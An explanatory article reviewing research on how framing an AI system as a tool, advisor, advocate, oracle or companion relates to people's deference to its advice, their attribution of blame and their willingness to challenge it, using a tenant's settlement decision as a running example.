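# How seeing AI as a tool, advisor, advocate, oracle or companion affects deference, blame and willingness to contest it

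## What are the frames through which people see an AI system?

In one day, someone might ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula, weigh up a job offer, draft a complaint to an airline and keep them company. The same large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that produces text, may handle all four requests, but the person sees it in a different role each time. Such a role is a frame, and what the person expects of the system and of themselves changes with it. Five frames are common: a tool that someone uses, an advisor that someone consults, an advocate that argues for someone, an oracle that gives the answer, and a companion that someone feels close to.

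The frame through which people see an AI may affect how much they defer to its output, whom they blame when things go wrong, and whether they challenge the output.

### Frame, label, capability and proper role

The word comes from sociology, where Erving Goffman used it for the schemas of interpretation with which people organise experience. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, applied the idea to AI, combining 57 interviews with AI professionals with a computer analysis of newspaper articles and Twitter posts. One of the main debates they found ran from AI as ordinary software tool to AI as humanlike coworker or companion. They also found that the professionals used frames to get through practical difficulties, among them the difficulty of assigning responsibility for what AI does to society. So a frame is partly a picture of the machine and partly a way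 of settling who answers for what. (The interviewees came from LinkedIn events about AI, and people with less interest in the subject may hold looser frames.)

The frame through which people see an AI system can differ from the label on the product. A company can call its software a "teammate" while the staff go on treating it as a search box. Experiments can test whether a label changes anything. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the message people saw about LLMs, then measured what people believed about LLMs and, in a second study, how far they relied on LLM answers.

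A frame can also be confused with what the system can do or with the role it ought to have. *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a paper by ten researchers for the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026, addresses both confusions. According to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the research centre where two of the ten work, the paper distinguishes three perspectives. The functional perspective covers which tasks the system performs and how independently, the experiential covers how people perceive and treat it, and the normative covers what role it should have and who stays accountable. Frames belong to the experiential perspective. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, but the distinction helps describe cases where the three don't match. For example, an assistant can perform a colleague's tasks and feel like part of the team without being able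 to take on a colleague's legal or ethical responsibilities. A system that chats naturally may also lead staff to treat it socially, whatever the organisation's policy calls it.

Much of the long debate over tools and teammates is about which of the two AI should be. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces it to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined a partnership between human and computer and Douglas Engelbart imagined a human-controlled system that extends the intellect. Ben Shneiderman now sides with Engelbart and wants "supertools". Even if he is right, most users could still treat a supertool as a friend.

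*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) says that with a traditional tool, a human starts the action, sets its limits and is fully accountable. Agents, meaning AI systems that take steps on their own, do not fit that description. The study rejects "tool" for agents because it implies that an organisation has nothing to rethink, and "teammate" because it implies an equality that does not exist.

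### Five frames and one settlement offer

In outline, the five frames differ like this:

| Frame | Who knows best | Who decides | Whose interests it serves | What counts as an error | What a user naturally does about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user | The user | The user's, through the task at hand | A malfunction, or a mistake in using it | Checks the input, tries again, switches tools |
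| Advisor | The AI on the subject, the user on their own situation | The user | The user's, all things considered | Advice that is wrong or does not suit the case | Asks for reasons, seeks a second opinion, discounts it |
| Advocate | The AI on how to argue, the client on what they want | The client sets the aim; the other side or a judge also has a say | One side's | A weak argument, an unauthorised concession, disloyalty | Gives new instructions, disowns the argument, replaces it |
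| Oracle | The AI | In effect, the AI | No one's in particular; it gives "the answer" | Hard to conceive of; perhaps a badly put question | Rephrases the question, or accepts |
| Companion | The AI knows the user, whatever else it knows | The user, with the relationship in mind | The user's wellbeing, and the bond itself | Coldness, or a failure to understand | Feels hurt, explains, forgives, leaves |

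These are the expectations that go with each role. They are not findings about what users do.

Suppose a tenant has moved out after a winter with a broken boiler and thinks her claim against the landlord is worth 4,000. The landlord offers 3,000. An AI tells her to accept.

Suppose a woman is using an AI to decide whether to accept a settlement offer. If she sees the AI as a tool, she enters her figures and treats its answer, "accept", as the result of a calculation. A 60% chance of winning 4,000, less 200 in costs, is worth 2,200, which is below the offer. If the answer looks odd, she checks the 60%, and if she settles for too little, she will probably think she got the calculation wrong.

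If the tenant sees the AI as an advisor, she treats the same word as a recommendation based on knowledge of housing disputes but no firsthand knowledge of her landlord. She asks for the reasons behind it and may well reject it. If she follows the advice and it turns out badly, both she and the AI could be blamed.

An advocate would have been negotiating for her, so "accept" would mean that it sees no more to win. She would then worry about whether it pushed hard enough. But if the chatbot is on the landlord's website, the same sentence comes from the other side's advocate, and she has good reason to discount it heavily. The advocate frame depends more than any other on whom the AI is working for.

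When she sees the system as an oracle, she asks whether to accept and treats the reply as final. If she later learns that a neighbour got 4,500, her first thought may be that she described her case badly.

If she sees the AI as a companion, she has been telling it about the cold and the quarrels for months, and she hears "take the money" as concern for her. Saying no can feel like snubbing a friend. She may also now be asking how to get the whole matter over with instead of what the claim is worth.

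The five frames are ideal types, deliberately pure descriptions that few real cases match. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) notes that assistance and companionship overlap in use and that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying architecture, though companions are distinguished by their relational purpose. *Digital Companionship* (2025), which surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, also describes overlapping uses. *Frictionless Love* (2026) sorted 8,207 interactions from Reddit forums into ten companion roles. Friend (36%) and romantic partner (31%) were the most common, but the roles also included coach and philosopher, with which people more typically sought knowledge, as they would with an advisor. The oracle frame overlaps most freely with the others. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an implicit role that cuts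 across tool, collaborator and companion, so a user can consult a companion as an oracle without thinking of it by that name.

Anthis and colleagues describe a different, earlier scheme that sorts AI at work into tool, servant, assistant and mediator, according to how much autonomy the AI has and how involved the human is. The scheme works well enough for factory software, but it doesn't address whose side the AI is on, a question the tenant badly needs to ask.

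### Dennett's three stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) offers a much older classification from philosophy, describing three stances a person playing chess against a computer might take to predict its next move. From the design stance, the player works through the program and assumes that every part functions as designed. From the physical stance, the player traces the machine's physical state forward using the laws of nature. This is hopeless for predicting chess moves, but it is how one predicts that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the intentional stance, the player credits the machine with goals and information and works out the most rational move. Dennett thought this was already the only practical way to predict the best chess computers of 1971. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and one person can switch at will, taking the intentional stance when playing against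 the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

Chen and colleagues built their messages on this scheme, matching "machine" to the physical stance, "tool" to the design stance and "companion" to the intentional stance. The scheme fits those three well, but not all five frames. Advisor, advocate and companion all invite the intentional stance, so the scheme does not distinguish them by whose goals the AI serves or how much authority it has. The oracle fits worst, because Dennett's stances are strategies for prediction and a person consulting an oracle wants an answer they could not have predicted.

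Dennett's scheme is more useful for explaining how people respond to failure. Someone taking the design stance treats a wrong result as a sign that something broke. Dennett observed that when people take the intentional stance and their predictions fail, they first suppose that the other party lacked some information or had different goals, and only later doubt its rationality. He was describing how we treat other people, so applying this to chatbots is a guess, though a natural one. If it holds, a tenant who gets a strange answer from an AI advisor would add the facts it seems to have missed and ask again. That is often sensible, but it also delays the conclusion that the advisor is no good.

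Dennett said that treating a computer as an intentional system does not depend on whether it is a moral agent. Someone can explain an AI's output by its "goals" and still hold only people responsible for that output.

### Measuring deference, responsibility and contestation

Deference means adopting an AI's answer, judgment or decision in place of one's own. It is something people do, whereas trust is an attitude, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people rely on systems to save time or effort as well as out of trust. People can also trust a system without deferring to it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charity donation with an LLM, with another person or with no one. They judged the LLM more rational, trustworthy and convincing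 than the human advisors, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. The LLM did favour donating. When the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

For numerical judgments the standard measure is the weight of advice. A person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

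If the tenant first values her claim at 4,000, the AI estimates 3,000 and she revises her estimate to 3,250, the weight she gives the advice is (3,250 − 4,000) / (3,000 − 4,000) = −750 / −1,000 = 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way to the AI's figure. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway and 1 that she adopted it.

A weight of advice of 0.75 is high by the usual standards. Bailey and colleagues (2023) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, and *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) gives their average as 0.39. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

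The first estimate is essential because a final answer close to the advice may involve no updating, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains. If the tenant had started at 3,250 and stayed there, her weight would be 0. The formula is also unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. Starting at 3,010 and ending at 2,990 gives a weight of 2, and starting at exactly 3,000 gives no value, a limitation that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes. In one of its analyses, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) dropped cases with a gap under five units and forced the rest into the range 0 to 1. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, instead capped values at −1 and 1, which preserves movement away from the advice. Averages can also hide differences between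 people. A group mean of 0.4 could come from everyone moving 40% of the way, or from four people in ten adopting the advice outright while six ignore it.

None of this shows whether the deference was wise. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. It argues that trust questionnaires and rates of agreement with the AI cannot detect either one. Only 22 of its 729 search results met its criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance.

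*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses one such measure, which compares the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer. For example, a housing caseworker might assess many claims with an AI's help. In 20 of them, her first answer is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches in 15, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. In 10 others, she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4, so her relative self-reliance is 0.4. Counting only her switches would give 21 out of 30 cases, but would not show that she takes bad advice nearly as readily as good.

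Responsibility attribution is people's judgment of who caused an outcome and who deserves the blame or credit. Researchers commonly measure it by describing a mishap and asking people to rate how responsible each party is. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome and being open to sanctions, regardless of whom observers blame. Laws, contracts and company rules determine who is accountable. The tenant may blame the AI entirely and still bear the loss herself.

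Contestation is any challenge to an output, whether by questioning it, overriding it, appealing against it or complaining about it. Researchers can count these challenges in records or ask people whether they would make them, and the two methods may give different results. Contestation is not the opposite of deference, because the tenant could question the AI for an hour and then do exactly what it recommends, or ignore the recommendation without a word.

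### When deference is a fault

Whether a weight of 0.75 was a mistake depends on what the claim was worth. If a tribunal would have awarded 3,100, moving from 4,000 to 3,250 cut the tenant's error from 900 to 150, and she should have moved further. If it would have awarded 4,200, the same move raised her error from 200 to 950. *Stuck on Suggestions* gives 0.5 as a generally rational weight for well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate, and advice from a clearly better-informed advisor would deserve more. People on average give advice less than half the weight, so deferring too little is also common.

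Raees and Papangelis do not count simply complying with an accurate system as appropriate reliance, because a person who does so is not distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. This definition is reasonable, but it is a severe guide to conduct for people who cannot tell good advice from bad. A tenant with no legal knowledge who follows a system that is right 95% of the time would score zero on self-reliance, though she may still be doing the best she can.

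Deference can also go wrong when the advice contains no error. Ibrahim and colleagues count as overreliance both adopting a wrong output and delegating when delegation is undesirable. What a tribunal would award is an uncertain matter of fact, but whether an extra 1,000 is worth six more months of fighting depends on how much the tenant minds the fight and how much she needs the money. Cheng and colleagues observe that such questions have no agreed correct answer and depend on the user's own values, which makes it much harder to distinguish use from overreliance. Measuring the weight of advice cannot separate the two. If the tenant cares a good deal about the answer but lets the AI settle it, she has given away a judgment that was hers to make, even if 3,000 was a fair price, though she has lost very little if she hardly minds either way.

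## Does calling an AI system a tool or a companion change how far people rely on it?

Presenting AI as a companion changes what people believe about it, but in the most direct experiment so far, it made almost no difference to how often they accepted the AI's answers. People in such experiments already have some idea of what AI is before a researcher describes it to them, so this section starts with those existing ideas.

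### What people already compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans what AI is like and why. They collected 11,790 usable metaphors from monthly samples of about a thousand people between May 2023 and August 2024, then sorted most of them into 20 groups with software and by hand. Tools (a calculator, a Swiss Army knife) and brains were the largest groups, at 10% each, followed by search engines at 9% and assistants at 8%. Genies and fortune tellers made up 4%, teachers 3%, friends 2% and gods 1%.

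Of the five frames, the tool is common, the advisor and oracle are less common, and the companion is rare. None of the 20 groups resembles an advocate. These matches are loose because a single metaphor can fit more than one frame. For example, one participant compared AI to a professor because it always has the answer, which sounds more like an oracle than a teacher.

The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% over the period. The researchers measured this by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about AI better than "it". A separate score for warmth rose by 41%, while a score for competence fell by 8%. The figures stop in August 2024, so they cover only the first two years of ChatGPT.

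The metaphors people chose for AI were also modestly associated with how much they trusted it. Demographics, the month of the survey and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The metaphor a person chose explained another 3 percentage points, and the warmth, competence and humanlikeness of the wording explained 6 more. People who called AI a god or a brain trusted it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, the survey can't show which came first. Someone who has had good results from ChatGPT may both trust it and choose a flattering metaphor for it.

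Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed active users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. Within each wave, whether people saw the AI as a tool or a social actor was linked to how credible they found it, through how much they enjoyed using it and how intelligent it seemed. The researchers then fitted a model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within one person. The results did not support a path in which a change in how someone saw the AI led to later changes in how much they enjoyed it and how credible they found it. The link within each wave may therefore reflect differences between the people who hold each view more than the effect of coming to see AI as a social actor.

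Luther and Sarigül, in *From Tools to Companions?*, expected users to drift toward seeing AI as a social actor over six waves. Their 1,007 participants drifted the other way, toward seeing it as a tool. The role people perceived did not affect how close they felt to the AI, and their intention to use it declined whatever role they gave it. In the same six-wave study, Utz, in *Communicative AI as Extended Mind*, found no significant effect of the perceived role on cognitive self-esteem, meaning people's confidence in their own thinking. (All three analyses come from one German institute, so they are closer to one body of evidence than to three.)

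The German drift toward "tool" does not necessarily contradict the American trend, because the two surveys measured different things. Cheng and colleagues questioned new members of the public each month, while the German researchers resurveyed people who already used AI. Public talk about AI could grow warmer even as individual regular users come to see it as more ordinary.

### Three videos about the same technology

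In November 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether the way LLMs are presented changes anything. They divided 470 American adults who knew little about AI into four groups at random. Three of the groups each saw a different video, which described LLMs as machines, as tools or as companions, and the fourth saw none. Each video lasted under five minutes and had the same narrator, nearly the same opening and a passage on how LLMs learn from data.

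The videos differed in one main section. The machine video explained that an LLM builds text by predicting one word at a time, picking among several probable words instead of always taking the most likely one. The tool video listed uses, from poems to health records, and advised viewers to be specific, ask again if an answer is disappointing, and refer back to earlier messages. The companion video compared talking to an LLM with talking to a close friend who cares about you, and ended by calling LLMs "social and intelligent beings".

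Afterwards, all participants rated how far LLMs possess 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physiological ones such as feeling tired. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own inferences and not just repeating the script.

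After five minutes of talk about empathy and friendship, most viewers still doubted that an LLM feels anything, though a little less than the others did. Their emotional rating of 2.15 was close to "not at all".

Companion viewers attributed the most mind to LLMs but trusted their results least, averaging 4.31 against 4.77 for tool viewers, with the machine and no-video groups in between. Tool viewers (5.39) and machine viewers (5.15) also felt more able to get an LLM to do what they wanted than people who saw no video (4.70). The difference in trust may arise because the tool video showed uses that work and gave instructions, whereas presenting an AI as a caring friend doesn't imply that it has the facts right.

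### Did the videos change what people did?

In August 2025 the researchers showed the same videos to 604 new people, none of them frequent users of LLMs, and added a task in which each participant answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers. Each question came with a response the researchers had prepared in advance and attributed to "Theta", a fictitious LLM. Half of Theta's answers were right, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves, regardless of whether the answer was right. One correct but contradictory response said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government had banned diving there completely, then that licensed companies run dives.

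The measure of reliance was agreement: whether the participant's final answer matched Theta's.

| Video | Agreement with Theta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 71.5 to 80.5% |
| Machine | 75.1% | 69.6 to 79.9% |
| Tool | 74.4% | 68.9 to 79.3% |
| Companion | 76.6% | 71.3 to 81.1% |

The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to LLMs, so they had understood its message, but agreement hardly changed. The intervals allow for a difference of a few points but make a large one unlikely.

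The groups did differ in how much contradictions reduced their agreement with the AI's answers. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. Among machine viewers, the drop was steeper, from 87% to 57%. Chen and colleagues also compared the odds of agreement, meaning the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing. They estimated that the odds for contradictory answers were about 35% of the odds for consistent ones among people who had seen no video, and about 19% among machine viewers.

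Machine viewers accepted consistent answers at least as readily as the other groups, which is why their overall agreement stayed at 75%. They were more suspicious only when they could see a fault. This effect has statistical support, but its size is uncertain. The interval around the 57% runs from 50% to 63%, which includes the average for all groups.

Reacting to contradictions did not help people answer correctly in this task, because a contradictory answer was just as likely to be right as a consistent one. People got about 45% of the questions right in either case, which is worse than guessing. The questions invited mistaken hunches, and people agreed with Theta somewhat more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Outside the laboratory, contradictions may well be a better sign of error, and reacting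 to them would then help people who saw Theta as a machine. The experiment shows that these people were more sensitive to a warning sign, but not that they relied on Theta appropriately.

Changed beliefs may have made little difference to behaviour partly because the change was small. In Chen and colleagues' exploratory analysis, participants who rated LLMs higher on cognitive capacity agreed with Theta more often, with each extra point associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement. The emotional capacities they attributed to LLMs made no detectable difference. The companion video had raised cognitive ratings by roughly half a point in the first study. Even if the link is entirely causal, that increase would lift agreement only from 75% to between 76% and 77%, a change that an experiment with 150 people in each group would usually miss. The companion message could therefore have worked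 as a theory of mind perception predicts and still have had almost no practical effect.

Contact with the system itself may be another part of the explanation, since reading eight paragraphs from Theta, half of them self-contradictory, undid some of the videos' effect. Viewers who rated LLMs after the questions gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them before, both in the companion group (5.41 against 5.83) and in the tool group (4.79 against 5.33).

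The task was also poorly suited to detecting a companion effect. It involved trivia, nothing was at stake, and Theta wrote like an encyclopedia. The video was about LLMs in general and gave viewers no reason to see Theta in particular as a friend. When a system sounds warm and remembers the user's week, every reply reinforces the idea that it is a companion, and people may consult it about decisions where feeling understood matters more than it does for trivia.

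### Expectations, motives and minds

A label can also set a standard against which people judge how an AI performs. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, showed this before the current chatbots existed. Participants planned a trip with a travel bot that was really a trained person typing replies. Beforehand, the researchers told participants that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, or gave them no comparison. The people typing did not know which description a participant had read.

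Before the conversation, people expected the competent-sounding executive and professional bots to be more usable than the toddler and teenager bots (3.10 against 2.41 on a 5-point scale). Afterwards, they rated the toddler and teenager bots as more usable (4.02 against 3.58) and were more willing to keep using them (4.25 against 3.42). Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judged the gap between what they expected and what they got, so a bot described as a toddler pleasantly surprised them when it could book flights. Warmth followed a different pattern, with people more willing to cooperate with bots whose descriptions sounded warm.

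In a further study, the researchers asked people which system they would like to try, and people preferred the ones described as competent and warm. A company might therefore attract users with one description and keep them with another. But the underselling worked because a capable human was doing the job. If the bot had booked the wrong flights, "toddler" would have been an accurate description and people would probably have had no reason to keep using it. The experiment also measured only ratings and intentions, not whether people accepted bad advice from the "professional" that they would have refused from the "toddler".

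Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) found that priming people's beliefs about a chatbot's motives could make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Describing an AI's motives is more specific than naming its role, and it directly addresses whose side the AI is on, which "tool" and "companion" leave open. But seeming trustworthy is a perception, and the videos show that perceptions can change without a change in agreement.

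The way an AI is described can strongly affect mind perception, the degree to which people believe it can think, intend and feel, but have much less effect on their views of AI in general. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 people, who read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion that could or could not set its own goals (autonomy) and could or could not feel (sentience). In the first two experiments, which tested one trait each, autonomy increased how much mind people saw in Corion by 1.5 standard deviations and sentience by 2.1. Effects on whether people thought AI in general deserves fair treatment or might cause harm were mostly between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation. Autonomy did not affect support for banning advanced AI. Sentience raised that support in one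 experiment, lowered it in the next and left it unchanged in the last.

That pattern fits the results from the videos. A message changes the belief it is about, has less effect on related attitudes and may not affect the final decision. Pauketat and colleagues did not measure reliance, so applying the last point to their study is an inference. In their final experiment, they removed the words "autonomy" and "sentience" but kept the descriptions of what Corion could do, and people's perceptions of its mind shifted much as before, which suggests that the descriptions mattered even without the labels.

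*What's in a Name?* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, applies the same idea to workplace roles. It examines whether calling an AI a teammate, a support or a tool affects people's acceptance of it by changing how much agency and conscious experience they see in it. It starts from the premise that the term "teammate" has spread faster than the evidence about it. The distinction between agency and experience is worth testing because, in the Theta experiment, only the capacities for thinking that people attributed to the AI predicted agreement. If that holds for teams, a label that makes an AI seem capable of thought should affect reliance more than one that makes it seem capable of feeling. Acceptance also differs from reliance, since an office can welcome an AI teammate and still check everything it produces. Some firms now go further and call an AI an employee, which also changes the organisation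 around it.

### When the label fails to take

A label can also fail to change how people see an AI. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues asked 217 people to imagine working in a team with an AI. They described the AI as a teammate to a randomly chosen half and as a tool to the rest. The descriptions did not change which role people thought the AI had. When the researchers regrouped participants by the role they had perceived, those who saw a teammate reported higher team cohesion. The strength of that link depended on trust in the AI.

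Random assignment makes two groups alike, apart from chance, in everything except the label. Once participants are regrouped by whether they saw the AI as a teammate, the groups can also differ in whatever led people to see it that way, and those differences could explain the result.

Suppose an office has 100 enthusiasts, who rate any team's cohesion at 6 out of 7, and 100 sceptics, who rate it at 4. What they call the AI has no effect on their ratings. If 80 of the enthusiasts and 20 of the sceptics see the AI as a teammate, and the rest see it as a tool, the average cohesion rating is (80 × 6 + 20 × 4) / 100 = 5.6 in the teammate group and (20 × 6 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 4.4 in the tool group. The 1.2-point difference looks like a large effect of the frame, but it comes entirely from the different mix of enthusiasts and sceptics in each group.

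Causation might also run the other way, with people who feel at ease in a team starting to count the AI as a member. The questions "Is it a teammate?" and "Is this a close team?" may also partly measure the same thing. Adjusting for trust can't rule out these explanations, because trust could affect the perceived role, result from it, or both.

The labels did not change how people framed the AI, so these experiments show a limit of labels but can't show whether a different frame would change reliance. Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their companion video changed viewers' beliefs but not their agreement with the AI. However, they did not ask viewers which role they now gave the AI, so their result applies to the video's message and the beliefs it changed.

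The same caution applies to every comparison of people by the frame they report, including the links between metaphors and trust and the results within single waves of the German survey. People who see AI as a companion may trust it more, but that doesn't show that a company could raise trust by renaming its product, or that a regulator could lower it by banning the name. Following the same people as their views change is a better test, because each person is compared with themselves. Klein and Utz did this and found no support for an effect of perceived role on credibility.

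### Does the tool frame make people careful?

There is little evidence so far that reminding people AI is only a tool makes them more careful, although this is a popular remedy for overreliance. Cheng and colleagues reasonably suggest that thinking of AI as a tool may be more accurate than thinking of it as a genie or a god.

In the video experiments, the tool frame did not appear to make people more careful. Tool viewers reported more trust than companion viewers. Their agreement with Theta was 74%, against 76% for people who saw no video, a difference well within chance. Greater sensitivity to contradictions appeared among machine viewers, who had learned how an LLM produces its text, but not among tool viewers.

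A good reason to expect this is that people don't check most of their tools. Someone using a calculator looks for mistyped digits but trusts the arithmetic. Likewise, a tenant who rechecks her odds after a strange result has no reason to recheck them after a plausible one. The tool video also left viewers more confident that they could use the system properly. That confidence helps if the usual problem is a vague request, but it may do harm if the usual problem is a fluent wrong answer to a good request.

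Besides presenting AI as a machine, the machine video explained that the system predicts likely words and chooses among them partly at random, which makes it unsurprising when a paragraph contradicts itself. The tool video also mentioned randomness, but as a useful feature that lets people get new hobby ideas by asking again. The effect could therefore come from seeing AI as a machine or from knowing why it makes mistakes.

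The metaphors people invent for AI suggest that the errors they expect from it are separate from the role they give it. One participant in the metaphor survey compared AI to a calculator whose output may need adjusting. Another compared it to an uncle who has a lot to say and is right half the time. The uncle is the more human comparison, but it also implies more checking. An experiment could vary role and dependability separately, using a dependable tool, an undependable tool, a dependable friend and an undependable friend, to test whether the role affects reliance once people know how often the system is wrong.

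## When do people follow an AI advisor, and when do they overrule it?

People tend to follow an AI advisor when they have no firm answer of their own. They are more likely to overrule it, or refuse its help, when they have watched it make mistakes or when it would act in their place. Much of the evidence comes from a laboratory procedure that is older than chatbots.

### The advice experiment

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran a typical experiment. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, and made a final guess, with a $10 raffle as the reward for accuracy. Some participants read that 163 was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, while others read that an algorithm had computed it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm simply averaged the guesses.

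The researchers then compared the weight of advice in the two groups. Because everyone received the same number, any difference between the groups comes from how the source was described, not the quality of the advice.

On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the algorithm's figure but only 30% of the way toward other people's. At those rates, someone who started at 143 pounds would have finished at 152 with the algorithm's advice or 149 with other people's. The true weight was 164, so both groups would have done better to move further.

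The pattern held when people forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers, many of them specialists in judgment and decision making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, these researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

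### Aversion and appreciation

The best-known evidence for that expectation came from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done on their course. One group first saw how a statistical model's forecasts had turned out for 15 students, another saw how their own had turned out, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

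The model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it than people who had not, because they had seen it make errors. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 on a 5-point scale, compared with about 3 among people with no experience of it. Seeing errors in human forecasts did not reliably reduce confidence in the human, even though those errors were larger.

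Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model beat the human. Even these people bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference in one of the four comparisons could have been due to chance.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Algorithm aversion, in the original sense, is a reaction to visible mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform mostly chose it over the human, and nobody in the weight-guessing experiment found out whether the advice was right before using it. Logg and colleagues also compared an algorithm with other people, whereas most of the 2015 studies compared it with the participant's own judgment. When Logg and colleagues did the same, the preference for algorithms weakened. It also weakened with expertise.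 National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

A later meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), offers a more general explanation. It covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for a personal approach. Otherwise, they prefer a human. By that rule, the tenant with the broken boiler might welcome an AI's estimate of what tribunals award but want a person's view on whether pursuing the case is worth it to her. The rule comes from comparing studies after coders rated each task on the two conditions, so it is better evidence of where these preferences appear than of what causes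 them.

Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It attributes much of the resistance to context and to how researchers study it, and describes attitudes as changing fast. Such an average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose.

Being able to overrule a system can also make people more willing to use it. In three later forecasting experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

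### Answering when one does not know

In the standard experiment, participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Someone who opens a chatbot usually hasn't done that, and may not have an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this situation in five experiments with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong because the researchers had picked details that people rarely write about online. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication with prerecorded wrong answers, the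 rates were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
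| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and it affected people about as much as when they sought it out.

Under this payment rule, answering pays only if you are more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 3, people without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, so they lost about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 6 cents per question. In experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, people with AI were also far more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 for people without it when no money was at stake.

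Money's effect on people's willingness to admit ignorance did not differ reliably with access to AI, though the researchers had predicted that money would increase this willingness less when AI was available. Money did make people consult the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and get more answers right when they had access to it. This suggests that some of the deference came from a lack of effort, and that people could do better when they had a reason to.

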